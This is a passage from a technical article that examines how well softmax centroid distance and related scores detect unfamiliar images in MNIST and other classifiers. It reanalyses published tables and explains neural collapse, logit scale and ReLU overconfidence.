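The original papers report modest gains, mostly for classifiers with many classes. The *Igeood* figures below are averages over two networks and eight unfamiliar datasets and use only the networks' final outputs.

| Method | Classifier trained on | Classes | AUROC of the method | AUROC of the top probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| KL matching | ImageNet | 1,000 | 0.887 | 0.852 |
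| KL matching | Places365 | 365 | 0.858 | 0.760 |
| *Igeood* | CIFAR-100 | 100 | 0.744 | 0.716 |
| *Igeood* | CIFAR-10 | 10 | 0.914 | 0.907 |
| *Igeood* | SVHN | 10 | 0.913 | 0.923 |

The gains for KL matching depend partly on artificial images. With the ImageNet classifier, its AUROC on computer-generated blobs was 0.99, against 0.80 for the top probability, but both scored 0.79 on photographs of places. Without the blobs, KL matching's average lead falls from 0.035 to 0.022. *Scaling Out-of-Distribution Detection for Real-World Settings* explains that the top probability does worse with many classes because a familiar photograph can receive a low top probability when several classes look alike. Templates can allow for this because they include how similar classes usually share probability.

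There is much less room for this benefit with only ten digits. In the table, the closest match to an MNIST classifier is the one trained on SVHN's house numbers, and there the top probability has the higher AUROC. But when the threshold lets through 95% of the familiar images, *Igeood* catches more of the unfamiliar ones than the top probability does on both SVHN networks (72.1% against 68.4%, and 78.3% against 76.2%).

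Tuning could also give *Igeood* an unfair advantage, because its temperature is tuned on a set of unfamiliar images, while the top probability has nothing to tune. *Dataset Identity, Not Novelty* (Lee and Kang, 2026) measured how much of such gains remained when detectors were tested on an unfamiliar dataset not used for tuning. Flexible detectors lost most of their gain, but choosing a single constant on a separate validation dataset, which is essentially how *Igeood*'s temperature was set, did not inflate the results. Temperature scaling alone, tuned in the same way, averaged 0.848 over all six classifiers, the same as the top probability, while *Igeood* averaged 0.857. The improvement of 0.009 therefore seems to come from the distance itself, but it is much smaller than the variation between datasets.

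Later tests of KL matching are less favourable. In *Revisiting Logit Distributions for Reliable Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2025), its average AUROC on ImageNet was 0.832, compared with 0.843 for the largest logit. In *OpenMIBOOD* (2025), a set of medical imaging benchmarks, it did worse than the top probability on brain scans and other images outside the training distribution. One of the tables uses the area under the precision–recall curve, which depends on how common each group is. There, KL matching scored 0.17 on the unfamiliar images closest to the training data and 0.94 on more distant ones, while the top probability scored 0.28 and 0.97.

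Another drawback of KL matching is that its computation grows with the square of the number of classes, because it compares each output with every template and each comparison runs over every class. *Predicted Embedding Power Regression for Large-Scale Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2023) calls this prohibitive for tens of thousands of classes. Ten digits require only about a hundred small calculations per image, so the amount of computation is no reason to avoid templates on MNIST. However, the published results give little reason to expect templates to help much there.

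### Was the centroid distance new?

In 2024 Sikar and colleagues wrote that, as far as they knew, no earlier work had used the distance from a softmax output to a class centroid to decide when to trust a classifier's predictions. This may be right on a narrow reading, because KL matching and *Igeood* use other distances and aim to detect unfamiliar images, whereas Sikar and colleagues use Euclidean distance and set their thresholds from misclassified images.

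Both earlier methods, however, already relied on comparing an output with a typical output for its class. For rejecting errors, the closest precedent is probably the top probability, since the bounds show that a cut-off on the distance is nearly a cut-off on that probability. Hendrycks and Gimpel used the top probability to detect the errors of their own MNIST classifier and reported an AUROC of 0.97, which leaves little room for a Euclidean distance to do better.

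### Centroids in feature space

Hess, Duivesteijn and Mocanu (2020) proved in *Softmax-based Classification is k-means Clustering* that a softmax classifier always assigns an image to the nearest of a set of centroids. These centroids are in the space of features, the activations just before the logits, not the space of softmax outputs. In the digit classifier, the feature space has 128 dimensions.

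The last layer has a weight vector wₖ for each class, and the logit of class k is the inner product f·wₖ, where f is the vector of features. (One can include the usual added constant, or bias, by treating it as the weight of an extra feature that always equals one.) Adding the same vector v to every wₖ adds f·v to every logit, which leaves the softmax output unchanged. The proof chooses v so that all the new vectors zₖ = wₖ + v have the same length. For ten classes this means solving nine linear equations, which is possible with 128 features unless the weight vectors are arranged in some special way, such as three of them on one line. The squared distance from the features to zₖ is then

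|f|² − 2f·zₖ + |zₖ|².

The first term does not depend on the class, and the last is the same for every class by construction. The nearest zₖ is therefore the one with the largest f·zₖ, and it belongs to the class with the largest logit.

The theorem covers only the step of K-means that assigns points to centres, despite the paper's title. The centroids zₖ come from the weights and need not be the averages of any images. They can have negative coordinates, while the features in many networks cannot be negative, so it may be impossible for any image to lie close to a centroid. The theorem therefore does not show that images gather around the centroids.

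The distance to the centroid is information that the classifier doesn't use to predict a class. Because the centroids are all equally far from the origin, each class's region is a cone with its tip at the origin, and the predicted class depends only on which cone contains the features. Hess and colleagues point out that softmax confidence is high for long feature vectors that point toward a centroid.

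For example, if an image's features give the logits 2, 1 and 0 in a three-class network without biases, the top probability is 0.67. Multiplying all the features by five makes the logits 10, 5 and 0 and raises the top probability to 0.993. Larger multipliers move the features farther from every centroid in feature space and bring the softmax output closer to a corner of the simplex. Hess and colleagues proposed a confidence score based on distance in feature space instead, which can be low for every class at once.

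## How tightly do digits, letters and photographs cluster in a digit classifier?

In 2025, Sikar and colleagues passed four sets of images through the same trained MNIST classifier: the 60,000 MNIST training images, the 550 digits and the 2,860 letters from the English Handwritten set, and 50,000 CIFAR-10 photographs in greyscale. They did not retrain or adjust the classifier for the new images. They measured the distance from each output to the centroid of the predicted digit and counted the outputs within nine radii between 0.05 and 0.8. The table gives the percentage of each set within six of these radii.

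| Radius | MNIST digits | Other handwritten digits | Letters | Grey photographs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 91.8 | 67.8 | 38.7 | 3.0 |
| 0.1 | 93.9 | 72.4 | 47.0 | 6.9 |
| 0.2 | 96.1 | 81.6 | 58.0 | 16.5 |
| 0.3 | 97.2 | 86.0 | 67.2 | 27.2 |
| 0.5 | 98.7 | 93.1 | 83.0 | 52.6 |
| 0.7 | 99.9 | 99.3 | 97.4 | 85.5 |

The order is what Sikar and colleagues expected and is the same at every radius, but the size of the gaps depends heavily on the radius. At a radius of 0.05, the share for MNIST is 53 percentage points above the share for letters, compared with only 2.5 points at 0.7.

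If outputs are spread evenly between the published radii, half of those for letters lie within about 0.13 of a centroid, and half of those for photographs lie within about 0.48. Ignoring the small difference between centroids and corners, a distance of 0.13 corresponds to a top probability of about 0.9, and 0.48 to a top probability between 0.54 and 0.66. So although the classifier labels both kinds of image wrongly, it is fairly confident about a typical letter and undecided about a typical photograph.

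The 550 digits are the only unfamiliar images in the experiment that the classifier could have read correctly. Of these, 177 (32%) fall outside the smallest radius, compared with 8.2% of the MNIST images. The sample is small, but another 550 digits from the same source would probably change the share by no more than about four points, far less than the 24-point gap. The gap may come from different handwriting, from the conversion to the MNIST format, which can change the thickness or position of the strokes, or from both. The letters went through the same conversion and still cluster much less tightly than the digits, probably mostly because of their shapes.

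### CIFAR-10 in its own network

CIFAR-10 has both the tightest and the loosest clustering in the published results. The Vision Transformer that Sikar and colleagues trained on the colour photographs places 98.8% of them within 0.05 of a centroid. These photographs are familiar data for that network, and its ten centroids represent classes such as airplanes and cats. The digit classifier places 3.0% of the grey versions within the same distance of a centroid.

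The 98.8%, like the 91.8% for MNIST, therefore measures how tightly a network clusters its own training data. Sikar and colleagues did not test the Vision Transformer on unfamiliar images, so the experiment does not indicate how many would fall into its clusters.

### The z in the cluster for 2

For each digit, Sikar and colleagues also looked for the letter whose output was closest to the digit's centroid. For 2, this was a lower-case z, at a distance of 0.00893. They noted that capital B, lower-case a and lower-case b, which looks like a 6, also strongly resemble digits.

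The z is closer to the centroid than most real 2s are. In the distances that Sikar and colleagues published in 2024, the median for correctly classified training images of a 2 is 0.0208. A threshold strict enough to reject the z would also reject more than half of the 2s that the network classifies correctly.

Lower-case z's are on average 0.210 from the centroid for 2, but most of them could still be in the tight cluster around it, because a few outputs near another corner raise the average a great deal. If the letters are divided evenly, the set has 55 images of each. Suppose 47 of the z's were 0.01 from the centroid for 2 and the other eight were near the corner for 7, about 1.4 away. The average would then be 0.21, even though 85% of the z's were in the tight cluster. Sikar and colleagues did not publish the share of each letter within 0.05 of a centroid, so the true split could be quite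 different.

Letters that look like digits probably do not account for all of the tightly clustered letters. There are 1,106 letter images within 0.05 of a centroid. A generous list of lookalikes might include O, o, I, l, Z, z, S, s, B, b, g, q and a, but those thirteen characters would supply at most 715 images. That leaves nearly 400 tightly clustered images of letters that do not obviously resemble a digit. This estimate is rough because some handwritten letters are ambiguous in ways that printed ones are not.

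### How many errors are in the tight clusters?

The MNIST clusters also contain errors. Sikar and colleagues report 632 correct predictions for every wrong one within a radius of 0.05, and 64 within a radius of 0.8, which covers nearly the whole dataset. They describe these as test set results in the text, but refer to the training set in the figure's caption. The caption is almost certainly right, because the training set's 59,074 correct and 926 wrong predictions give a ratio of 63.8, while the test set's ratio is 60.7.

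The ratio of 632 to 1 implies that about 87 of the 926 errors are inside the 0.05 radius. The remaining 839 are among the 4,944 outputs outside it. The error rate is thus 0.16% inside the tight clusters and about a hundred times higher, 17%, outside them. For images from MNIST itself, a tight cluster is good evidence that the prediction is right.

The evidence is much weaker for other images. About 9% of the misclassified MNIST images are in a tight cluster, compared with 39% of the letters and 3% of the photographs. The classifier is wrong about every image in all three groups, yet a letter is about four times as likely as a misclassified MNIST image to be in a tight cluster. An error rate measured on MNIST therefore does not apply to a batch that may contain letters.

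The same arithmetic is less reassuring for the Vision Transformer, because a much larger share of its errors are inside the tight clusters. Its ratio of correct to wrong predictions is 197 to 1 within a radius of 0.8 and 536 to 1 within 0.05. This implies about 250 errors among the 50,000 photographs, with about 92 of them (36%) in the tight clusters. The Vision Transformer makes fewer errors than the digit classifier and clusters its training data more tightly, but a person who reviewed only the outputs outside the 0.05 radius would find fewer than two in three of its errors, compared with about nine in ten of the digit classifier's.

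### What a tight cluster contains in a mixed stream

Someone using the classifier will usually want to know what share of the tightly clustered images are unfamiliar, which depends on how common unfamiliar images are. If half the images are MNIST digits and half are letters, tightly clustered digits make up 45.9% of all images and tightly clustered letters make up 19.3%. Letters are therefore 19.3/(45.9 + 19.3), or about 30%, of the tightly clustered images.

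The next table repeats this calculation for other mixtures. Each entry is the share of the tightly clustered images that do not come from MNIST, calculated from the published counts.

| Images mixed with MNIST digits | 10% of the stream | 50% of the stream | 90% of the stream |
|---|---|---|---|
| Other handwritten digits | 8% | 42% | 87% |
| Letters | 4% | 30% | 79% |
| Grey photographs | 0.4% | 3% | 23% |

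Keeping only the tightly clustered images removes most photographs but leaves many letters. It also hardly changes the proportion of other handwritten digits, though this may be harmless if the classifier classifies them correctly.

Falling outside the tight clusters is stronger evidence that an image is a letter than falling inside is that it is a digit. MNIST digits are 2.4 times as likely as letters to fall within 0.05 of a centroid, and letters are 7.4 times as likely as MNIST digits to fall outside that distance. In the evenly mixed stream, 88% of the images outside the tight clusters are letters. Loose clustering can therefore be a useful warning even where tight clustering offers little assurance that the data are familiar.

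### Estimating the AUROC

Sikar and colleagues did not calculate an AUROC, but the published counts allow an estimate. The AUROC here is the chance that a random MNIST digit is closer to its predicted centroid than a random image from the other set is to its own. The estimate assumes that outputs are spread evenly between consecutive published radii.

A randomly chosen MNIST digit is closer to its centroid than a randomly chosen letter is to its own in about 77% of pairs, which is an AUROC of about 0.77. In 56.3% of pairs, the digit is within 0.05 of its centroid and the letter is not. In another 35.5%, both are within 0.05. The counts do not show which is closer, so half of these pairs (17.7%) are counted as correct. The remaining pairs, in which the digit is outside the radius, add about 3.2%.

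| Set compared with MNIST | Estimated AUROC | Lowest and highest values the counts allow |
|---|---|---|
| Grey photographs | 0.965 | 0.95 to 0.98 |
| Letters | 0.77 | 0.59 to 0.95 |
| Other handwritten digits | 0.62 | 0.31 to 0.93 |

The estimate for photographs is fairly reliable because so few of them are in the smallest radius. For letters, the AUROC depends mostly on how their distances compare with those of digits inside that radius. It would be 0.59 if the tightly clustered letters were all closer to the centroids than the tightly clustered digits, and 0.95 if they were all farther away. At least one letter, the z, is closer than many digits. A table with more radii, such as 0.01 and 0.02, would remove much of the uncertainty.

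Centroid distance separates the 550 unfamiliar digits from the letters with an estimated AUROC of 0.66, within a possible range of 0.51 to 0.80. It is much more effective at separating MNIST digits from photographs.

### What the experiment leaves out

The most important missing figure is the classifier's accuracy on the 550 handwritten digits, which Sikar and colleagues did not report although the labels were available. The network may have classified almost all of them correctly, including most of the 177 outside the smallest radius, or it may have misclassified many with high confidence. The experiment therefore shows that clusters loosen under a same-class shift, but not whether accuracy also falls.

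Distance from the centroids is also not compared with the top probability, although a top-probability cut-off of about 0.96 should accept nearly the same images as the 0.05 radius. The large differences between photographs and MNIST digits are therefore evidence that confidence differs between the two sets, but they do not show that centroids work better than the top probability.

The results come from a single trained digit classifier. Training starts from random weights, so another run could produce a network with the same accuracy on MNIST but different outputs for letters and photographs. The large number of photographs reduces uncertainty about this network, but not about how other networks would behave.

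The MNIST figures are for the images on which the network was trained, which could make familiar data look more tightly clustered than it is. The effect is probably small here. Sikar and colleagues (2024) found that the mean distance for correctly classified zeros was 0.0166 on the training images and 0.0141 on the test images. For eights, the means were 0.0619 and 0.0616. Accuracy was also nearly the same on both sets, so the share of test images within 0.05 should be close to 91.8%. The difference could be large for a network that fits its training images much better than new ones.

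### Other networks trained on MNIST

Experiments with other networks suggest how far these results depend on one classifier. Hendrycks and Gimpel published some of the earliest comparable figures in 2016, for a network with three layers of 256 units and no convolutions. *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data* tested LeNet, a small convolutional network that had an error rate of 0.51% on the MNIST test set. LeNet's training included random crops of the digits and weight decay, a penalty on large weights that is known to reduce overconfidence.

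The LeNet figures in the table come from *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data* (2018), and the others from Hendrycks and Gimpel. Both papers used the top softmax probability as the score. The table gives the mean score for each set of images and the score's AUROC for separating that set from MNIST.

| Images | Mean, network without convolutions | AUROC | Mean, LeNet | AUROC |
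|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST test images | – | – | 0.991 | – |
| Omniglot | 0.86 | 0.96 | – | – |
| notMNIST | 0.92 | 0.85 | – | – |
| EMNIST | – | – | 0.821 | 0.883 |
| Fashion-MNIST | – | – | 0.654 | 0.972 |
| Grey CIFAR-10 | 0.87 | 0.95 | 0.492 | 0.996 |
| Gaussian noise | 0.91 | 0.90 | – | – |
| Uniform noise | 0.83 | 0.99 | – | – |
| Smoothed noise | – | – | 0.463 | 0.998 |

The grey photographs have a mean top probability of 0.87 in one network and 0.49 in the other. For Sikar and colleagues' classifier, the published distances imply a mean between about 0.57 and 0.68. The cause of this variation is unclear, because the three networks differ in design and training and the researchers may have converted the photographs differently. But the means vary too much for the 3.0% in the 2025 experiment to be a general figure for photographs in digit classifiers.

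High mean confidence on unfamiliar images can accompany a high AUROC. Hendrycks and Gimpel's network has a mean top probability of 0.83 on uniform noise, but the AUROC is 0.99 because nearly all digits receive a higher top probability than the noise does. On Gaussian noise, where each pixel is a random draw from a bell curve, the mean is 0.91 and the AUROC drops to 0.90. The network's mean on the MNIST digits it misclassifies is 0.86, no higher than on Omniglot characters and slightly lower than on photographs.

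Letters are harder than photographs to separate from digits, both for LeNet and for Sikar and colleagues' network. With a cut-off that accepts 95% of MNIST images, LeNet also accepts 37.4% of EMNIST, 12.1% of Fashion-MNIST and 0.3% of the grey photographs. In the 2025 experiment with Sikar and colleagues' network, a radius of about 0.15 accepts 95% of MNIST, roughly 52% of the letters and 12% of the photographs. LeNet accepts a smaller share of both letters and photographs, although the letters come from different collections.

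The gap between letters and other images widened when the researchers trained LeNet to give low top probabilities to noise. In the strongest version of this training, the mean for photographs fell from 0.49 to 0.10 and the mean for clothing from 0.65 to 0.24, but the mean for EMNIST letters fell only from 0.82 to 0.75. The paper attributes this to the similar structure of letters and digits.

An image can receive a high top probability without resembling a digit. The researchers searched for changes to smoothed noise that would raise its top probability, altering each pixel by at most 0.3 on a scale from 0 to 1. In ordinary LeNet, the mean top probability rose from 0.463 to 1.000, rounded to three decimals. The AUROC fell to 0.031, so the altered noise nearly always scored as more familiar than a real digit. In another test, they multiplied the pixel values of uniform noise by a growing factor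 until the top probability reached 99.9%, and the median factor needed was only 1.5. When they clipped the pixels back to the permitted range, 98.7% of these images still had a top probability above 95%. Such images are unlikely to occur by accident, but all of them would fall in or near a tight cluster.

### Recent measurements

Raina and Schmah (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection from Small Training Sets using Bayesian Neural Network Classifiers*, trained LeNet-5 networks on far fewer images and compared nine scores for detecting unfamiliar images. One score is the entropy of the softmax output, which is low when one class has nearly all the probability and high when the probability is spread out. It usually ranks images much as the top probability does. The table gives each network's accuracy on MNIST and the AUROC of the entropy score for four unfamiliar datasets.

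| MNIST images for training | Accuracy | Fashion-MNIST | Omniglot | Kuzushiji-MNIST | notMNIST |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 84.2% | 0.52 | 0.15 | 0.66 | 0.54 |
| 1,000 | 88.3% | 0.68 | 0.86 | 0.73 | 0.66 |
| 5,000 | 97.0% | 0.79 | 0.72 | 0.84 | 0.82 |

With 500 training images, the network was usually more confident about Omniglot characters than about MNIST digits, so tight clustering would have wrongly marked the Omniglot characters as more familiar. The AUROC for Omniglot rose to 0.86 with 1,000 images and fell to 0.72 with 5,000, even though accuracy on MNIST improved throughout. The AUROC for the other three datasets rose steadily, but with 5,000 images it was only 0.79 for Fashion-MNIST, compared with 0.972 for the 2018 LeNet trained on the full MNIST dataset. Raina and Schmah got much better results with their own score, which compares an image's logits with those of the nearest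 training images. When they trained on 5,000 images and averaged the logits over 500 networks, with weights drawn at random from a learned distribution, the score's AUROC for Fashion-MNIST reached 0.98.

High accuracy on MNIST does not guarantee good detection of unfamiliar images either. *Possibilistic Predictive Uncertainty for Deep Learning* (2026) compared several ways of measuring uncertainty in convolutional networks, using the area under the precision–recall curve instead of the AUROC. DUQ had an accuracy of 98.65% and scored 0.985 on Kuzushiji-MNIST and 0.979 on Fashion-MNIST, while RKL-PN had an accuracy of 99.21% but scored only 0.538 and 0.722. These methods do not use the top probability as their score, and they also train the networks differently, so these results offer little evidence about centroid distance itself.

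Letters and clothing differ from MNIST in where the images come from as well as in what they show. *Out-of-Distribution Detection using Counterfactual Distance* (2025) avoided the difference in source by training a network only on the MNIST digits 0 to 5 and using 6 to 9 as the unfamiliar images, so the handwriting and image processing were the same for both groups. The paper's proposed alternative to confidence, a score called counterfactual distance, reached an AUROC of 0.892. With a threshold that accepted 95% of the familiar digits, it accepted 44% of the unfamiliar ones. In one example, the network classified an 8 as a 3, although the image was closer to the training images of a 2 in the network's internal features.

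## Why do unfamiliar images also land in tight clusters?

A digit classifier's training loss covers only digits, so the positions of its outputs for letters, photographs or noise are a by-product of how the network learned to separate the digits.

### The pull towards the corners

For an image whose true class is y, the cross-entropy loss is −log p_y. Substituting the softmax formula turns this into

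log(exp(z₁) + exp(z₂) + … + exp(z_K)) − z_y.

The gradient of this loss with respect to the logits is the softmax output minus the one-hot label, which is 1 for the true class and 0 for every other class. Training moves the logits against this gradient, so it raises the true class's logit in proportion to 1 − p_y, where p_y is the true class's softmax probability, and lowers each other logit in proportion to that class's probability.

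For the clear 3 with the output 0.991, 0.007, 0.002, the gradient is −0.009, 0.007, 0.002. The network already classifies the image correctly and the gradient is small, but it would reach zero only if the true logit's lead over the others became infinite.

The pull also fades quickly. Suppose training could move the ten logits of one image freely while the nine wrong logits stayed equal to each other. The correct logit's lead over them, g, would then grow at a rate close to 10e⁻ᵍ, so after t units of training it would be about log(10t). Each tenfold increase in training would add 2.3 to the lead and divide the distance to the corner by ten. This is only a rough guide, because real training changes weights that all images share.

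Because the weights are shared, training can also tighten all the clusters at once. If an image is classified correctly, multiplying all its logits by 1.1 widens the gap between the correct logit and each of the others, which lowers the loss. Late in training, the network can therefore keep reducing the loss on most images by enlarging its logits, without changing any predictions. Larger logits also raise the loss on misclassified images, which counteracts this growth. The digit classifier's 926 training errors and stopping after ten passes probably both helped to keep its centroids slightly inside the corners.

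Some training methods use target outputs away from the corners. With label smoothing of 0.1, the label for a 3 assigns 0.91 to the digit 3 and 0.01 to each of the other nine, so outputs gather around a point 0.095 from the corner. The network could then cluster its familiar data very tightly without placing any of it within 0.05 of a corner, which is one good reason to measure distances from centroids.

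### Neural collapse

A similar tightening happens one layer earlier, in the features. Papyan and colleagues described it in 2020 and called it neural collapse. Harun, Gallardo and Kanan (2025), in *Controlling Neural Collapse Enhances Out-of-Distribution Detection and Transfer Learning*, list its four properties:

- The features of each class concentrate around a single mean.
- Measured from the average of all features, the class means have equal lengths and are as far apart as possible.
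- The last layer's weight vector for each class lines up with the mean of that class.
- The predicted class is the one whose mean is nearest.

With three classes, the means point 120° apart. With ten, the angle between any two is about 96° (its cosine is −1/9). Mathematicians call this arrangement a simplex equiangular tight frame.

Cross-entropy favours collapse because the loss on an image depends only on its features and its label. If the length of the features is limited, the same feature vector is best for every 3, however the digit was written. According to *Beyond the Class Subspace* (2026), later theoretical work confirmed that the collapsed arrangement has the lowest possible cross-entropy loss under mild conditions. (Those conditions must include some limit on size, because otherwise larger logits would always lower the loss further.)

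Features collapse fully only when training continues long after the network has stopped making errors on its training set. *MahaVar* (2026) notes that researchers see the same pattern developing well before that point in many kinds of network. The digit classifier still made errors when its training ended, so its features had probably collapsed only partly.

Collapsed features always give tightly clustered outputs, but outputs can also cluster tightly when the features are spread out. If one image's top logit leads nine equal rivals by 8 and another's leads by 20, their top probabilities are 0.997 and almost exactly 1. Both outputs lie within 0.004 of the corner, although the images' features must differ a great deal. An unfamiliar image can likewise land in a tight cluster even if its features are far from those of familiar images.

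### The scale of the logits

Suppose an image's top logit is 4 higher than the other nine, which are all equal. Its top probability is then 1/(1 + 9e⁻⁴), or 0.86. Halving the temperature doubles the gap to 8 and raises the top probability to 0.997 without changing the predicted class.

| Temperature | Lead after division | Top probability | Distance to the corner |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 | 0.451 | 0.579 |
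| 1 | 4 | 0.858 | 0.149 |
| 0.5 | 8 | 0.997 | 0.003 |

An output is within 0.05 of a corner if its largest logit leads nine equal rivals by at least about 5.2, or by 3.3 if only one rival has any noticeable probability. Two networks can make identical predictions, and so have the same accuracy on every dataset, even if one's logits are twice as large as the other's. If every image has a lead of 4 over nine equal rivals in the network with smaller logits, none of its outputs is within 0.05 of a corner, but all of the other network's are, because their lead is 8.

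Comparing the share of outputs in tight clusters between networks therefore requires a common calibration, such as setting each network's temperature so that its probabilities match its accuracy on held-out familiar images. Some of the gap between the Vision Transformer's 98.8% and the digit classifier's 91.8% may come from a difference in logit scale. Within one network the scale is the same for every dataset, so comparing the shares for letters and digits is safer.

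Very large logits also cause a problem that *Understanding Softmax Confidence and Uncertainty* (2021) calls saturation. In ordinary 32-bit arithmetic, the top probability rounds to exactly 1 once the largest logit exceeds the others by about 19. If this happens to both familiar and unfamiliar images, no threshold can separate them. To avoid this, the paper divides the logits by 10 before calculating the entropy.

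Using the same temperature for every image cannot correct for differences between images, however. Hess and colleagues pointed out that long feature vectors can produce high confidence. If we ignore any bias term, doubling the length of an image's feature vector has the same effect as halving the temperature for that image alone. An unfamiliar image whose feature vector points only vaguely towards the 3s can still land in the cluster for 3 if the vector is long enough.

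### Differences that the network discards

A network can tell ten digits apart while ignoring most of what is in an image. All MNIST images, for example, show pale strokes on a black background. A feature that detected this would have the same value for every training image, so it would not help tell a 3 from an 8. If the network ignores such properties, an unfamiliar image that lacks them can receive almost the same features as a digit. Researchers call this feature overlap or feature collapse. It differs from neural collapse, which concerns the training images of one class.

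The layers shrink enough that many different images can produce the same output. An MNIST image has 784 pixels and the digit classifier has 128 features, so there are at least 656 independent directions in which a small change to the pixels leaves the features the same, to a first approximation. The softmax output depends only on nine differences between logits, so at least 119 independent directions in feature space do not affect it at all. Two images can therefore have the same output but different features, and a method that uses the features can still separate them. If the features are also the same, every method that uses only the last layers will fail to separate them.

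Yang, Kar and colleagues (2025), in *Domain Feature Collapse*, tried to prove that this loss is inevitable when all the training images come from one domain, such as X-rays or satellite pictures. They divide an image x into class features, which determine its label y, and domain features, which show what kind of image it is and are independent of the class features. The proof assumes that training finds a representation z that minimises

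I(x; z) − β I(z; y),

where I is mutual information, a measure of how much one variable reveals about another, and β sets the balance between the two terms. Any information about the domain increases the first term. It cannot help with the second, because every training image has the same domain. The best representation therefore contains no domain information.

The conclusion follows, but ordinary training does not minimise this quantity. Cross-entropy has no explicit penalty on I(x; z), so any compression has to come from the network's design or the training process. Yang and colleagues accept that full compression may not occur in practice, but they use a further inequality to argue that partial compression would also make detection unreliable.

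Experiments with DINOv2, a network already trained on a wide variety of images, offer more direct evidence. They used an image's distance to the nearest training images in the network's feature space to flag unfamiliar images. With a threshold that accepted 95% of familiar images, the original network also accepted 0.9% of images from other domains. After the network was fine-tuned on a single domain with cross-entropy, a nearest-neighbour score accepted 25.4%. Fine-tuning did improve the detection of new classes within the domain, where the share accepted fell from 79.7% to 61.9%. These figures are averages over ten datasets, and they fit the idea that training for a narrow task sharpens the differences between classes and erases other differences.

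The effect on the top probability varies widely. For a ResNet-50 fine-tuned on images of colon tissue, a cut-off on the top probability accepted 3.3% of chest X-rays, 38.2% of MNIST digits and 96.1% of texture photographs. The average over eight outside datasets was 53.0%, which the paper's abstract mistakenly gives as the figure for MNIST. Averaged over the training datasets, the same method accepted 38.9% of images from other domains and 61.8% of images from new classes in the same domain. Images from another domain were therefore usually easier to detect, but not as easy as their appearance would suggest. Yang and colleagues point out that they did not measure mutual information itself, and that a detector can perform badly because it makes poor use of information that the features still contain.

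### Far from the data

Overlap occurs only when an unfamiliar image resembles a familiar one inside the network. *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data* proves that high confidence can also arise without any resemblance. The theorem covers networks built from ReLU units, which leave positive numbers unchanged and replace negative ones with zero.

While the same units stay active, such a network only multiplies its inputs by fixed numbers and adds constants. The input space therefore divides into a finite number of regions, and within each region every logit is a linear function of the pixels plus a constant. Multiplying all the pixels of an image x by a growing factor α produces inputs αx that lie along a ray from the origin. Each region is convex, so the ray can never return to a region it has left. Since there are finitely many regions, the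 ray must eventually stay in one.

In that last region, the logit of class k is α(vₖ·x) + aₖ, where vₖ and aₖ are constants. The class with the largest vₖ·x gains on all the others at a steady rate as α grows. If this is class k, its probability is

1 / (1 + Σ exp(α(vⱼ − vₖ)·x + aⱼ − aₖ)),

where the sum runs over the other classes j. Every exponent goes to minus infinity, so the probability goes to one. For example, suppose three logits are 0.5α, 0.2α + 1 and 0.1α.

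| α | Logits | Predicted class | Top probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5, 1.2, 0.1 | second | 0.55 |
| 10 | 5, 3, 1 | first | 0.87 |
| 30 | 15, 7, 3 | first | 0.9997 |

The theorem requires that no two classes have identical vectors v in the same region, which is almost certain in a trained network. It then applies to almost every direction x; the exceptions are directions in which classes tie exactly for the steepest slope. Changing the temperature does not stop the top probability from going to one, because it divides every slope by the same number.

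The softmax alone does not cause the tight clusters. The paper contrasts ReLU networks with radial basis function networks, whose logits are sums of bell-shaped bumps centred on the training images. For an image far from all the training images, every bump is close to zero, so the logits are nearly equal and each of the K classes has a probability of about 1/K.

The paper acknowledges that the theorem is limited for images because pixels have a maximum brightness, so no real image can lie arbitrarily far along a ray. How much the theorem matters for images therefore depends on how far they must be scaled before confidence becomes high. The median scaling factor needed to give uniform noise a top probability of 99.9% was 1.5 for the MNIST network, but for the networks trained on photographs it ranged from 8.1 for CIFAR-10 to 28.1 for SVHN. Multiplying uniform noise by 28.1 and clipping it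 to the permitted range leaves about 96% of its values at the maximum, which produces a nearly blank white image. After clipping, 99.9% of the SVHN network's noise images still had a top probability above 95%.

Training the MNIST network to give low confidence to noise raised the median factor from 1.5 to about 3 × 10¹⁵. The new factor is far beyond the range of any image but still finite, as the theorem requires.

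### Adapting a network to new data

Adaptation methods can also produce tight clusters directly. Some adapt a trained network to a new unlabelled dataset by changing its weights to reduce the entropy of its softmax outputs. Entropy is zero only at the corners, where one digit has probability 1, so these methods pull outputs towards the corners as training does, but without labels to identify the correct corner.

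The entropy of an output is H = −Σ pᵢ log pᵢ, and its slope with respect to logit i is −pᵢ(log pᵢ + H). A step that reduces entropy raises the logits of classes with a probability above e⁻ᴴ and lowers the rest. The shape between 3 and 5 in the first section has probabilities of 0.513 for 3, 0.464 for 5 and 0.023 for 8. Its entropy is 0.786, so e⁻ᴴ is 0.456. A small step changes the three logits in the proportions +0.061, +0.008 and −0.069, which at first lowers the logit for 8 and widens the lead of 3 over 5. Repeated steps take the output to the corner for 3, even if the writer meant a 5.

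Real adaptation methods change weights that all images share, so each image affects the predictions for the others. If most predictions on the new data are right, adaptation can move uncertain images into the correct clusters and improve accuracy. If a group of letters or badly distorted digits starts nearest the wrong corner, the same process can turn uncertain errors into confident ones. At the extreme, a network could reach zero entropy by assigning every image to the same digit with probability one, which would give 10% accuracy on a dataset with equal numbers of each digit.

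Entropy can fall without changing any predicted class. For an image whose top logit exceeds each of the other nine by 4, doubling all the logits reduces the entropy from 0.72 to 0.03. Centroid distances measured after entropy minimisation are therefore weak evidence of whether the new data are familiar, because the method has already reduced them.

### Why confidence often falls anyway

The digit classifier put only 3% of the greyscale photographs in tight clusters, and the top probability separates many datasets quite well, even though these mechanisms seem to imply that classifiers will be confident about nearly everything. *Understanding Softmax Confidence and Uncertainty* offers an explanation based on two tendencies of ordinary training.

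The last layer tends to spread its weight vectors evenly, much as in neural collapse. Under assumptions about the shape of the classes, the paper proves that this arrangement minimises a regularised form of the cross-entropy loss. This arrangement also maximises the region where unfamiliar features receive low confidence, at least under the paper's linear approximation of that region.

The network also responds selectively to the patterns that distinguish its classes. A convolutional filter responds most strongly when a patch of the image matches its weights. Unfamiliar images contain fewer of these patterns, so their features tend to be shorter. The patterns that do occur tend to be in unusual combinations, so the features point less clearly towards any class. The paper found both effects in ResNet-18 networks trained on several datasets.

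It combines the two tendencies in a simplified formula. Let s be the length of the features and c the cosine of the angle between them and the weight vector of the predicted class. If the weight vectors are evenly spread and all the other classes are equally unlikely, the top probability is

1 / (1 + (K − 1) exp(−s(c + 1/(K − 1)))).

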